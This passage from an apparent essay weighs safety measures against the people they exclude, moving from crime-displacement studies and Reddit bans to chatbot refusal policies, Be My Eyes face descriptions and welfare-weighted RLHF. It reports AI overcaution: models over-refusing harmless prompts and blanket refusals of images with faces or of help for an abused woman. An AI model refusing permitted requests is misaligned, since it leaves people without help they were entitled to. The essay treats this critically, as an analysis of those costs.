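Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. Assuming that offenders won't move to the next street is therefore safer than assuming they won't change their methods or choose other victims.

These figures are also only a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a lower standard than proof. Some displacement doesn't appear in the data, such as when an offender moves to another police district or takes up internet fraud.

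Later reviews of policing found similar results. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 78 tests of policing focused on small, high-crime places. Crime fell slightly on average, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

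Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* gives two reasons why nearby places might become safer. Offenders may not know how far the extra risk extends. The police in Five Oaks gave the same explanation for the small fall in crime around the gates. Offenders may also decide that the crime is no longer worth the trouble.

The largest experiment is less reassuring. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the streets that got extra attention, but some of it, especially property crime, seemed to move to nearby streets. The results rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%. Random assignment makes this study more convincing than most of those in the reviews, although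 it covers only one city and two kinds of intervention.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive move more easily than crimes of passion. If they are right, the reviews are a poor guide to what happens to people who sleep in doorways. People kept out of a doorway still need somewhere to sleep that night, while a bored teenager may stop spraying graffiti when a wall becomes harder to reach.

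### Adapting the test to platforms and chatbots

For a learned system, the target and buffer may be kinds of conversation or groups of users instead of streets.

| | Ban on an online community | Policy of refusing certain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Abuse in the banned community | Harmful answers to those requests |
| Buffer | Abuse by its members elsewhere on the platform and on other sites | Harmful answers to reworded requests, in other languages or from other chatbots |
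| Control | Abuse in similar communities that its members rarely visit | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects |

Suppose a refusal policy cut harmful answers from 100 to 70 a week, while harmful answers to reworded requests rose from 80 to 90 and those on unrelated subjects, the control, stayed at 1,000. The WDQ would again be −0.33. The control matters because a chatbot that gains users will probably give more harmful answers of every kind. But if the company releases a new model in the same week as the policy, the control can't separate their effects.

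It is better for the developer to introduce the policy for randomly chosen users first, much as Bogotá did with randomly chosen streets, and then compare them with the other users, including the requests that each group rewords. But users can share a wording that gets round the policy, so it may be safer to randomly choose whole workplaces or regions.

A developer can search its own records for reworded requests, but it can't see what people ask another company's chatbot. Trying another chatbot takes seconds, much less effort than a burglar needs to find a new target. Many criminologists expect offenders to give up when a new opportunity takes too much effort, so the low displacement rates in studies of crime may not apply to refusals.

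### Where banned users went

In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after Reddit, a discussion site, banned nearly 2,000 of its communities, called subreddits. They used 16 million comments by about 17,000 users. Of these users, 15.6% left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users increased their toxicity by more than 70%. Inside Reddit, the ban seems to have reduced abuse overall but made a small group of users much more toxic. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) studies the same ban with a method that, like the WDD, subtracts the change in a comparison group.

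Studies that look only at Reddit can't show what people did after they left it. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities to websites their leaders had set up. The communities were The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and Incels, for men who blamed their looks for their failure to find a partner. The_Donald had about 80,000 active users in the 120 days before Reddit stopped most of the community's members from posting, and its new site had about 38,500 in the next 120 days. For Incels, the number fell from about 18,100 to 2,270.

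Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that the number of posts fell in both communities after they moved. In the raw totals, The_Donald's posts fell by about 10%, while Incels' rose by about 15% even though only an eighth as many people were writing them. The people who moved had already been the most active, and those the researchers could match by username posted less than before. Members of The_Donald also became more toxic and more hostile towards their opponents, while most changes among Incels were not statistically significant. Both communities shrank, but counting users alone would have made the outcome look better than it was.

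Some banned Reddit communities moved to Voat, a similar site with looser rules that closed in 2020. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) compares activity on Voat in the 90 days before and after several bans. Posts and comments linked to FatPeopleHate, a community that mocked fat people, rose from 180 to 46,750. Those linked to GreatAwakening, a community for the QAnon conspiracy theory, rose from 3,727 to 36,051. Ahmed did not track individual users, so some of this activity may have come from people who had never belonged to the Reddit communities.

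The number of FatPeopleHate's Voat posts that discussed moving from one site to the other rose from about 7 to about 260. Their share of the group's Voat posts fell from 3.8% to 0.6% because the total grew even faster, so a researcher who looked only at the share might have concluded that migration had slowed.

The new arrivals may also have changed Voat for people who had nothing to do with the bans. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) compared six Voat communities on ordinary subjects, such as jokes, video games and technology, with their Reddit equivalents. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity in the Voat communities rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to over 0.24 by mid-2018. It more than doubled in Voat's joke community but stayed flat in Reddit's. Across the whole period, however, average toxicity was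 almost the same in the two sites' technology communities.

This evidence suggests displacement but doesn't prove it. Tomašević and colleagues could not tell which newcomers came from banned communities, and Voat's loose rules might have made it more toxic even without the bans. Reddit's communities are also an imperfect control, since some banned users may have moved into them. But Reddit's joke community was so much larger that a few thousand newcomers would hardly have changed its average toxicity. If the bans did cause the rise on Voat, the people who had joined Voat to share jokes were a group absent from Reddit's decision.

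The people in these studies lost a whole community, and some of its leaders had prepared a new site. A chatbot user whose harmless question is refused is usually alone and may not know where else to ask. Although another chatbot is easy to reach, that user may be less likely than a member of The_Donald was to find a substitute.

### What happened to the person who moved

Displacement statistics measure the harm that the served group fears. The COPS Office guide suggests that police might count "nuisance behaviors such as loitering, traffic conditions, and vagrants". Police who do this count a homeless man only as a nuisance. The analyst records displacement if he moves from the target area to the surrounding buffer area, but success if he leaves the city, finds a flat or dies.

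Research on street prostitution in London has a similar gap. After the police and the council closed streets and stepped up patrols, there was little sign that the women had gone to work elsewhere. In its summary, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that many gave up the trade, and lists the case as one where displacement did not occur. Whether that was good for the women depends partly on how they paid their rent afterwards, which the summary does not mention.

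Checking whether harm was moved instead of reduced requires a second record that follows the people who moved. Suppose 12 people regularly slept in the apartment doorway before the warnings began, and an outreach worker looks for them a month later.

| Where they are now | People | Displacement count | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doorway in the buffer area | 4 | 4 people displaced | They are wetter and sleep less, and two have lost their bags |
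| A car park across the city | 2 | Nothing | One can no longer walk to the clinic that supplies his medicine |
| A shelter | 3 | Nothing | They have beds indoors, but one had to give up her dog |
| Nobody knows | 3 | Nothing | Unknown |

Of the 12 people who left the target area, six still sleep outside, and the outreach worker knows of only three who now sleep indoors. The other three are missing and could be anywhere, so between 50% and 75% of the 12 still sleep outside. Leaving out the missing people would give 67% and hide the uncertainty. The WDQ suggests a larger improvement. With a steady control, the fall of 12 in the target area and the rise of 4 in the buffer area give a WDQ of −0.33, which would mean that two-thirds of the problem had gone.

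The second account should include gains as well as losses, since a warning that leads someone to accept a shelter bed may have helped. It also needs its own control, because people who sleep rough often have to move anyway. The outreach worker should follow a similar group whose doorway has no loudspeaker. If half of them also move within the month, the loudspeaker caused fewer of the moves than a reader would infer from the table. The people themselves should help decide what to record, because a property manager might not think to ask about a dog.

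A chatbot's refusal rates by group show how often people fail to get an answer, but not what they do next. A developer could ask a sample of users what they had wanted to know, whether they found it elsewhere, how long that took and whether the answer was right. Suppose a woman asks in Vietnamese how to leave a violent husband without him finding out, and the chatbot refuses because the question mentions violence and secrecy. If she gives up, she is still living with him, but the displacement count stays at zero because no harmful answer appears anywhere.

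If a landlord's chatbot won't help a tenant write to the council about a neighbour who has collapsed twice, the developer would have to ask the neighbour as well as the tenant whether the refusal harmed them. The developer should report these losses next to the displacement figures rather than subtract one from the other, because subtracting would require deciding how many prevented burglaries are worth a night without shelter.

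## Deciding whether the cost is justified

After recording a safety measure's gains and losses, a developer still has to decide whether to keep it. The decision is easiest when the developer could get the same safety without the losses.

### Avoidable costs and real conflicts

Economists say that one option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The options that nothing dominates make up the Pareto frontier. A developer can apply this idea by listing the possible designs and recording how safe each one makes the served group and how much it excludes everyone else. If another design is just as safe and excludes less, the extra exclusion is avoidable. If every design that excludes less is also less safe, safety and inclusion do conflict, and somebody has to choose who bears the loss.

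In the audit of 21 models, Qwen-2.5-7B refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama-3-8B and complied with about as few toxic ones, so on those two measures most of Llama's over-refusal was avoidable. The two models' compliance with toxic prompts differed by about one answer out of 655, so a tester should decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as "just as safe."

Rosenberger gives an example from New York, which locks its fire hydrants but lets residents ask the fire department for a temporary spray cap. The cap turns a hydrant into a sprinkler, so people can cool off in a heatwave while the locks stay on the other hydrants. The harm from the locks was therefore partly avoidable, although the caps only help people who know they can ask for one.

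An assessment should score the effects on each group separately, since an average can hide a small group's losses, and it should score financial cost too. A night porter who can tell a burglar from a man sheltering from the rain might be as effective as a loudspeaker and exclude far fewer people, but the owner would have to pay the porter's wages. If the owner won't, it is more honest to say that the exclusion saves money than that safety requires it.

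A frontier also includes only the designs that somebody has thought of. The group that the current design serves has little reason to look for others, and many researchers treat the trade-off between safety and helpfulness as inevitable. So it seems fair to ask whoever proposes a measure to show which alternatives they tried and how each group fared under them.

### Four rules and one example

Suppose the search leaves three policies for the loudspeaker at an apartment entrance used by 900 residents and 100 outsiders. The strict policy plays a warning whenever anyone sits down. The targeted policy plays it only when somebody blocks or forces the door, and the open policy never plays it. The numbers are each person's gain or loss compared with having no loudspeaker.

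| Policy | Each resident | Each outsider | Residents' total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | +2 | −5 | 1,800 | 1,300 |
| Targeted | +1.5 | −1 | 1,350 | 1,250 |
| Open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No policy dominates another, so the choice depends on the rule:

- Counting only the residents selects the strict policy, with 1,800.
- Adding up everyone's gains and losses also selects the strict policy, by 1,300 to 1,250.
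- A harm limit of 2 rules out the strict policy, because outsiders would lose 5 each. The targeted policy has the higher total of the two that remain.
- The max-min rule selects the open policy, because under the other two somebody ends up below zero.

When the doorway sleepers stood to lose 50 in total and the residents to gain only 10, recording the sleepers' losses was enough to reverse the decision. Here, including the outsiders cuts the strict policy's lead over the targeted one from 450 to 50 but doesn't reverse the decision. A developer could find the absent group, measure its losses accurately, give them full weight, and still end up with the same policy.

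A lead of 50 is fragile, though. The targeted policy would have the higher total if there were 113 outsiders instead of 100, or if each lost 5.6 instead of 5. An estimate of how many people the warnings affect could easily be that far off.

Someone who has seen the table can get whichever policy they like by choosing the harm limit. A limit below 1 leads to the open policy, a limit from 1 up to just under 5 leads to the targeted policy, and a limit of 5 or more leads to the strict policy.

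The choice of policy also depends on the baseline. If the strict policy is already running and the owner counts losses from there, each resident loses 0.5 under the targeted policy and 2 under the open one, and nobody loses anything if the strict policy stays. All three policies then satisfy a harm limit of 2, and the strict one has the best total. The max-min rule also selects the strict policy if the owner applies the rule to changes rather than to how well off people are. An owner could therefore install the loudspeaker first and use the harm limit to defend it afterwards. Measuring losses from the situation before the loudspeaker was installed prevents this.

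### The case for favouring residents

A landlord has duties to tenants that it doesn't have to strangers. Tenants pay rent and are entitled to expect a safe entrance. Most people also accept that we may do more for those we are responsible for, as parents do for their children.

Special duties seem to justify giving extra benefits to your own people more easily than imposing losses on others. A parent may buy her own child a bicycle, for example, but may not take one from the child next door. A landlord who keeps people from sleeping in his doorway could reply that they lose nothing they had a right to, since the doorway was never theirs. That reply has some force for a private doorway, less for a public bench, and very little for a chatbot sold to everyone, because its developer has taken money from the people it refuses.

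### Adding up everyone's welfare

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for using totals in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among risky prospects follow the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences follow them too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite this theorem to justify building their method on weighted sums.

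The theorem doesn't fix the weights, however. Giving every outsider a weight of zero satisfies all three premises, so the theorem allows the rule that counts only residents. To exclude that rule, we have to add the premise that society should prefer an option if some people prefer it and nobody objects. Equal weights require the further assumptions that everyone matters equally and that a loss of 1 means the same for an outsider as for a resident.

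Harsanyi had another argument for equal weights, in which you choose a policy knowing that you are equally likely to turn out to be any of the 1,000 people. The strict policy is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 to you and the targeted one 1.25, so if you care only about expected value, you choose the strict one.

Critics usually attack the premise about society's preferences. The economist Peter Diamond's objection can be illustrated with a shelter that has one free bed and two people who need it equally. Tossing a coin and giving the bed to the first name in the alphabet produce the same total, so Harsanyi has to treat them as equally good. Most of us think the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both people a chance. The sleepers could make a similar complaint about a policy whose losses fall on the same 100 people every night.

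### The worst off

The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing rules without knowing who they would be, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he denied that they would gamble on the rules with the best average outcome. He thought it reasonable to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad when the choosers have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring.

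The apartment entrance meets these conditions only in part. We know that 900 people are residents and 100 are not. A loss of 5 might be one that someone could hardly accept, such as a winter without shelter, but a loss of 1 probably isn't. Rawls's reasoning therefore counts much more against the strict policy than against the targeted one. He also meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for individual decisions like this one.

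The max-min rule is unattractive when applied mechanically, because it requires 900 people to give up 1.5 each so that 100 people can avoid losing 1 each, and it would require the same of nine million. Harsanyi objected that anyone who lived by the rule could never fly to another city for a better job, because the plane might crash.

The rule is more plausible when we apply it to people's lives as a whole. Someone sleeping in a doorway is probably worse off than any resident under all three policies. That is a good reason to give that person's losses extra weight, though not necessarily absolute priority.

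### What each person could reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to take each person's loss seriously without giving the worst off a veto. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether somebody could reasonably reject a principle, we compare one person's objection with another's and don't add them together. His example is a technician receiving painful shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching.

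In a rough version of Scanlon's approach, a person's complaint against a policy is how much better they would have done under the policy that suits them best. Using the figures in the table, an outsider has a complaint of 5 against the strict policy, and a resident has a complaint of 2 against the open policy. Against the targeted policy, an outsider has a complaint of 1 and a resident a complaint of 0.5. The largest complaint against the targeted policy is therefore smaller than the largest against either of the others, and we get this result without choosing a harm limit. Scanlon himself would also consider factors other than the amount of welfare, such as whether a person had a fair chance to avoid the loss.

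Many people find it hard to accept that the number of people affected matters so little. If the strict policy spared a million residents a bad fright each night, most of us would want that to carry some weight against a hundred people's discomfort.

A harm limit is a compromise between these views, since it allows a model to maximise total welfare only as long as nobody loses too much. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the effects of such limits from the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. When a model maximised total welfare, some people did worse than if it had picked between answers at random. Limits removed the larger losses, but average welfare fell further as the limit became tighter. Most of this fall came from protecting a small number of people, which left everybody else worse off. These results are useful evidence, although the researchers calculated them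 from fitted preferences and didn't observe anyone using the models.

These limits apply to a person's average over many decisions, which may be too weak. An average harm limit of 2 would allow the apartment building to use the strict policy one night in four and the targeted policy on the others, because 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. A sleeper driven out into the snow on the strict night would still suffer a harm of 5.

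### People in serious danger

Another view is that people who face violence should come before people who lose a convenience. Anyone who defends a strict policy this way has to show that it reduces violence and that the people it excludes are not in similar danger. The evidence doesn't show that spikes and divided benches reduce violence, and the rough sleepers they exclude are often in similar danger, since a lit doorway may be the safest place they have.

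When both points hold, averages can hide how much individuals stand to lose. The residents' total of 1,800 might come from 900 people who each feel a little calmer, or from 18 people who each avoid an attack that would have harmed them by 100. In the second case, if the targeted policy reduces the harm to each of those 18 by only 75, each has a complaint of 25 against it. The largest complaint against the strict policy is still the outsider's 5, so comparing complaints now favours the strict policy, even though the totals haven't changed.

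This assumes that we compare people after the fact. Beforehand, nobody may know which residents an attacker would choose. Each of the 900 then has a 2% chance of avoiding a loss of 100, an expected benefit of 2, so the targeted policy is again the better choice on this comparison. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right. It seems safest to treat people as in serious danger when someone can identify them in advance, as with a woman whose violent ex-husband knows her address.

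### One scale for violence and lost access

All these calculations put an attack and a night without shelter on the same scale. People make such trade-offs in their own lives. Someone may sleep in a risky doorway because the shelter won't take her dog, and most of us accept a small chance of dying when we drive to work. If we refuse to compare the two kinds of harm, we can't explain why a city shouldn't close every street at night.

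Weighing benefits against risks is harder when one person gets the benefit and another bears the risk. If a death counts as 10,000 and a refused question as 0.01, a million refused questions are as bad as a death. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, but few people would say that a model should help with a murder to avoid the refusals. Giving absolute priority to preventing violence is no better. It would justify refusing every question about medicines or kitchen knives, because each refusal slightly lowers the chance of an attack.

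It helps to ask how much the exchange rate affects the decision. In the example, suppose that the residents' gains are in safety, the outsiders' losses are in access, and w is how much one unit of access matters compared with one unit of safety. The totals become:

strict: 1,800 − 500w

targeted: 1,350 − 100w

open: 0

The strict policy has the highest total if w is below 1.125, the targeted policy if w is between 1.125 and 13.5, and the open policy if w is above 13.5. Two people who differ by a factor of ten over how much access matters could therefore agree on which policy to choose. If the ranking changes within the range of w that reasonable people defend, the developer should report the two kinds of harm separately and acknowledge that the decision depends on a value judgment.

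### Describing faces to blind people

Vulnerable people were on both sides of a dispute over whether an AI app should describe faces in photographs. In March 2023 Be My Eyes, a company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing an app that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe pictures. One tester, Jonathan Mosen, used it to tell the shampoo from the conditioner in a hotel bathroom. Then the app stopped telling him about people's faces. He felt he should have the same information as a sighted person, according to *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a July 2023 New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald.

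OpenAI had several reasons for the restriction. The model could recognise some public figures and might misidentify someone less famous. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using biometric information such as a faceprint. OpenAI also worried about what the model would say about a person's gender or emotional state. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* notes that Google was stricter, and its chatbot Bard refused all images of people.

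In September the app went from blurring faces to rejecting any image that contained one. Writing for the sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, David Redmond describes furious arguments in users' Facebook groups. Some people had just heard descriptions of their own children for the first time. But he also reports that the app once told him somebody's name without being asked, so the privacy concern had some basis.

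Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) distinguished identifying people, which it agreed raised hard legal questions, from describing what they look like. Without descriptions, it said, blind people have trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photos. The app was describing faces again the next morning. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) said the company was designing safeguards to let Be My Eyes describe faces and people "without identifying people by name".

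In the terms of the earlier example, blocking every face is the strict policy, describing people without naming them is the targeted one, and naming everybody is the open one. The people pictured are now the served group. Blocking faces protects them completely but deprives blind users of a great deal. Describing them does most of them very little harm, because any sighted passer-by can see the same things. Naming them could lead a violent man to a woman who has moved and changed her name, so a harm limit would rule it out. Comparing complaints also favours the targeted policy, because the woman's complaint against naming is far larger than a blind user's complaint about not hearing a stranger's name. Adding up everyone's benefits and harms probably favours it as well, but a rule that counted only the people pictured would still block every face.

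This depends on the model describing people without naming them. OpenAI reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone. By September 2023, 16,000 testers were asking for about 25,000 descriptions a day. If 1,000 of those requests had asked for a name, a 2% failure rate would have let through 20 a day. In OpenAI's tests the model never got the name right, which protects people in hiding but might lead a blind user to mistake a stranger for her sister.

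Some of the remaining cost may be avoidable. One participant in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of blind people's privacy, said she would consider using AI to check her appearance if it processed faces on her own device. That would keep her pictures from the company, but it wouldn't satisfy a bystander who objects to being described at all. An app could also name only people who had agreed to it, such as the user's friends. OpenAI considered letting well-known people opt out of recognition instead, but people who have never heard of the app wouldn't know to opt out.

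Describing people without naming them seems to have lasted as an approach. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the app described people's gender, age, appearance and ethnicity. Blind users valued these descriptions, though the app made mistakes. OpenAI has also moved towards narrower restrictions on image generation. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post by a member of its staff, describes replacing blanket refusals with more precise rules.

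The argument has since moved to glasses with cameras and to software that identifies people by name. *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* (Hill, Huang and Isaac, 2026) describes a feature called Name Tag. An internal document from May 2025 set out a plan to release it first to people at a conference for the blind and then to the general public, but Meta did not carry out the conference launch. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, urged regulators to block the feature as a grave risk to privacy and safety. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), Meta removed the code in June, a day after WIRED found it in the app. The company denied that the two events were related.

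Blind people's needs are a real argument for such a feature, but they don't justify giving it to everyone. One can ask whether Meta would still build it if only blind people could use it. Even with that limit, a stranger might have reason to object to being named.

*Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) describes growing bans and investigations. These have some basis, since *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the glasses' AI can analyse what the camera sees without turning on the recording light. Yet an optometrist near Manchester says that most of his customers for the glasses have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. According to *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (SmarterArticles, 2026), he wrote to the Guardian in August that press coverage of "pervert glasses" had made his patients afraid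 of what strangers would think of them. He is one optometrist who sells the product, so his letter can't show how common this fear is. But a ban on recording need not cause the stigma he describes. A light that came on whenever the camera was in use would protect bystanders better than the present one and still let a blind person have a menu read aloud.

### Who should decide

If all 1,000 people at the apartment entrance voted, the strict policy would probably win by 900 to 100. A committee with half its seats for each group would stop the residents from imposing that policy, but it would also let either group block any change, so whichever policy was already in place would stay.

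Dividing the decision may work better. Outsiders know best how the warnings harm them, and residents know how much safer they feel. Neither group should set the harm limit alone, because each would choose one that suits itself. A body that answers to both, such as a city council, should set the limit, the rule and the baseline before anyone has seen the table. This is as close as most real decisions can come to Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing who you will be.

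In 2023 blind users had a company to argue for them, and they got their descriptions back a day after the company spoke up publicly. The strangers in their photographs had no such advocate, and most could not have known the app existed. Their interests depended on consent laws and OpenAI's own policy staff. Advocates also have interests of their own. *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta said in August 2026 it would give 15,000 pairs of its glasses to an Irish sight-loss charity. The charity can still speak for blind people, but it should disclose the gift when it speaks about the glasses.

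Redmond compared the dispute to the rule that a taxi driver must accept a guide dog. Everyone now understands that the passenger's right comes first, but he pointed out that neither society nor the law had settled the question about faces. The analogy supports describing a stranger's face more than naming the stranger, because the driver's inconvenience ends with the journey, while a stranger named by an app can't become anonymous again.

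Laws can take years, and developers have to release something in the meantime. OpenAI talked in 2023 about seeking "democratic input", and its system card left open whether visually impaired people should get special consideration. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights and limits, but point out that ordinary RLHF already sets the weights through the choice of raters. A developer who has made no explicit decision has therefore favoured some people over others anyway. Until a legislature or regulator takes over, the developer can at least publish its rule, its baseline and the largest loss it is willing to impose, so that the people who bear that loss know what to challenge.

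## Changing the objective and the rules around the system

A system can exceed a limit on losses even after the limit is published. A developer can build the limit into the objective the system learns from, or leave the objective alone and change the rules around the system, for instance by letting people appeal or by setting an end date for the measure.

### A reward that includes other people

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions and learns which of them bring the most reward. If the reward covers only the agent's own task, training gives it no reason to avoid harming anyone. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term for other people. In their basic set-up, the agent finishes its task and then others have to live with whatever it has left behind. Leaving out a discount for the future, the new reward is:

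reward = own reward + caring coefficient × expected future value to others

The last part is how well other people can expect to do after the agent stops. The designer sets how much this counts by choosing the caring coefficient.

Suppose a strict policy gives the software at the apartment entrance a reward of 10 but does 4 units of harm to others, while an open policy gives a reward of 7 and does them no harm. If harm to others is weighted by a coefficient c, the strict policy is worth 10 − 4c and the open policy is worth 7. The two are equal at c = 0.75, and the software learns the open policy when c is higher. A developer who trains only on residents' ratings has in effect set c to 0.

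A worst-case version replaces the expected value with the lowest possible value. Suppose the loss of 4 is an average, because the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that others lose 1 under the strict policy and a 20% chance that they lose 16. The worst-case version uses the loss of 16, so the software switches once c exceeds about 0.19.

Another version penalises the agent for making others worse off than before but gives it no credit for making them better off. Suppose the strict policy makes the people in the doorway worse off by 4 and the shop next door better off by 4. Under the basic reward, these effects cancel out, and the software picks the strict policy whatever the coefficient. The no-worse-than-before version ignores the shop's gain, so the threshold is 0.75 again. However, its baseline is the moment when the agent starts, so if an earlier loudspeaker has already driven the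 sleepers away, the agent is not penalised for keeping them away.

Alamdari and colleagues tried these rewards in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, two agents each have to make a box in a factory with only one key. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The table shows how the results changed with the first agent's caring coefficient.

| Caring coefficient | First agent | Second agent | Total |
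|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With a coefficient near zero, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't finish. Putting the key back leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so the first agent does it if the coefficient is just above 1/90. Above 1, the first agent waits while the second uses the key. Waiting leaves the first agent 8 worse off and the second 8 better off, so the total stays the same.

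The designer can also set a separate coefficient for each person. In another gridworld, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. That agent loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through it. If the first agent's coefficient for the second is 0, the first agent walks through the garden. At 1, it walks around. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too, even though the first agent's coefficient for the third is still 1. Separate coefficients can therefore cause exclusion if they are badly chosen.

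A third gridworld shows how the versions differ when several people want the same doll. An agent plays with the doll and then leaves it somewhere for whoever comes next. With the basic reward, the agent leaves it close to most of the others, and with the worst-case reward, it shortens the trip for whoever is furthest away. With the no-worse-than-before reward, the agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

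The method has known problems outside these toy worlds. Real people don't wait for a machine to finish before they act, although Alamdari and colleagues also have a version for agents that act at the same time. An agent penalized for harm only when it stops may learn never to stop, though they prove that this can't happen if every step carries a penalty and finishing is possible. People's gains and losses may also be on different scales. A designer could also make the coefficient negative, and the agent would then learn to harm somebody on purpose.

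### One vector for everyone

For models that choose between two options, such as two chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues have a method that works from ordinary comparisons. They describe every option by a list of features and assume that a person's benefit from it is a weighted sum of those features. For each decision, they take the difference in features between the two options and multiply it by the chance that the model picks the first one, minus one half. The average over all the model's decisions is a vector they call its impact. A person's average gain, compared with tossing a coin every time, is then:

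gain for person n = θₙ · ψ

Here θₙ is the list of that person's weights and ψ is the impact. The dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding the results. Two models with the same impact are equally good for everybody on average, even if they differ inside.

Suppose half of the entrance software's decisions are whether to play a warning and half are whether to switch on a light. The impact then has two numbers, one for each kind of decision, ranging from −0.25 (never) to +0.25 (always). Residents give warnings a weight of 2 and lights a weight of 1. People who sleep in the doorway give warnings a weight of −6, but they give lights a weight of 2 because a lit doorway is safer for them too.

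| Policy | Impact (warnings, lights) | Each resident | Each sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warn, always light | (0.25, 0.25) | +0.75 | −1 |
| Best policy under a harm limit of zero | (0.083, 0.25) | +0.42 | 0 |

If the residents have 90% of the weight and the sleepers 10%, the first policy has the higher total. A harm limit of zero adds the condition that −6 × warnings + 2 × lights must not fall below zero. The developer therefore has to stay on one side of a straight line through the set of possible impacts. Since the total is linear too, finding the best policy is a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely.

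The solution also shows that, in this example, the limit has the same effect as raising the sleepers' weight from 0.1 to 0.3 while the residents' stays at 0.9. At those weights, the residents' benefit from warnings exactly balances the sleepers' loss.

But the policy that meets the limit still plays a warning two-thirds of the time, because "no harm" here means no worse than a coin toss. Before the loudspeaker, there were no warnings. If the developer uses that as the baseline and assumes the light was on half the time, the software may warn at most one time in six, and only because the extra light makes up for the warnings.

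Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a model trained with ordinary RLHF has the same impact as one that answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice, as long as people ask it the same kinds of questions as in training. If a group has no raters, none of its members can be picked.

They illustrated the method with four sets of human choices. In the first, people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity each made 45 choices about where to send donations. The third consisted of trolley problems, in which people choose which of two groups to save, and the fourth was the Community Alignment data on chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what counted in an option's favour and disagreed about how much. In the trolley and chatbot data, people often wanted opposite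 things.

Such disagreement particularly worsened results under a rule that lets a randomly chosen person decide. The rule gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but it fell short of the best possible total by 16% for kidneys, 26% for chatbot answers, 31% for food and 42% for trolley problems.

In the kidney and trolley data, the method measures only the welfare of the people who answered the questions. A patient who doesn't get a kidney appears only as a list of features, such as years on the waiting list. A limit on harm to the respondents does not protect that patient, so a developer still has to collect judgments from the people affected.

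The results also depend on the assumption that benefits are linear in the features. To test it, the researchers added squared terms, so that a tenth year of waiting could matter less than the first. This improved predictions of kidney choices from 87.8% to 89.1%, but did not clearly improve predictions in the other three sets. Repeating the analysis with the extra terms changed little. Where benefits were curved, treating them as linear would have reduced total welfare by about 1% for kidneys and at most 4% in the other sets.

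That reassurance about curves doesn't extend to missing features. If no feature records whether an answer included the address of an open shelter, squaring won't add that information. The guarantees are also exact only if the developer freezes the model's internal representation of the options and trains a simple final layer on top, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes both. Some finer results are unreliable too. When the researchers split each person's chatbot choices in half, the two halves gave quite different estimates of how much one person's participation left another worse off (a correlation of 0.39).

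### Training for the group that does worst

A developer can also apply the max-min rule directly, as Chakraborty and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF. As *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) explains, they train a separate reward model for each group, then train the language model to raise whichever group's score is lowest.

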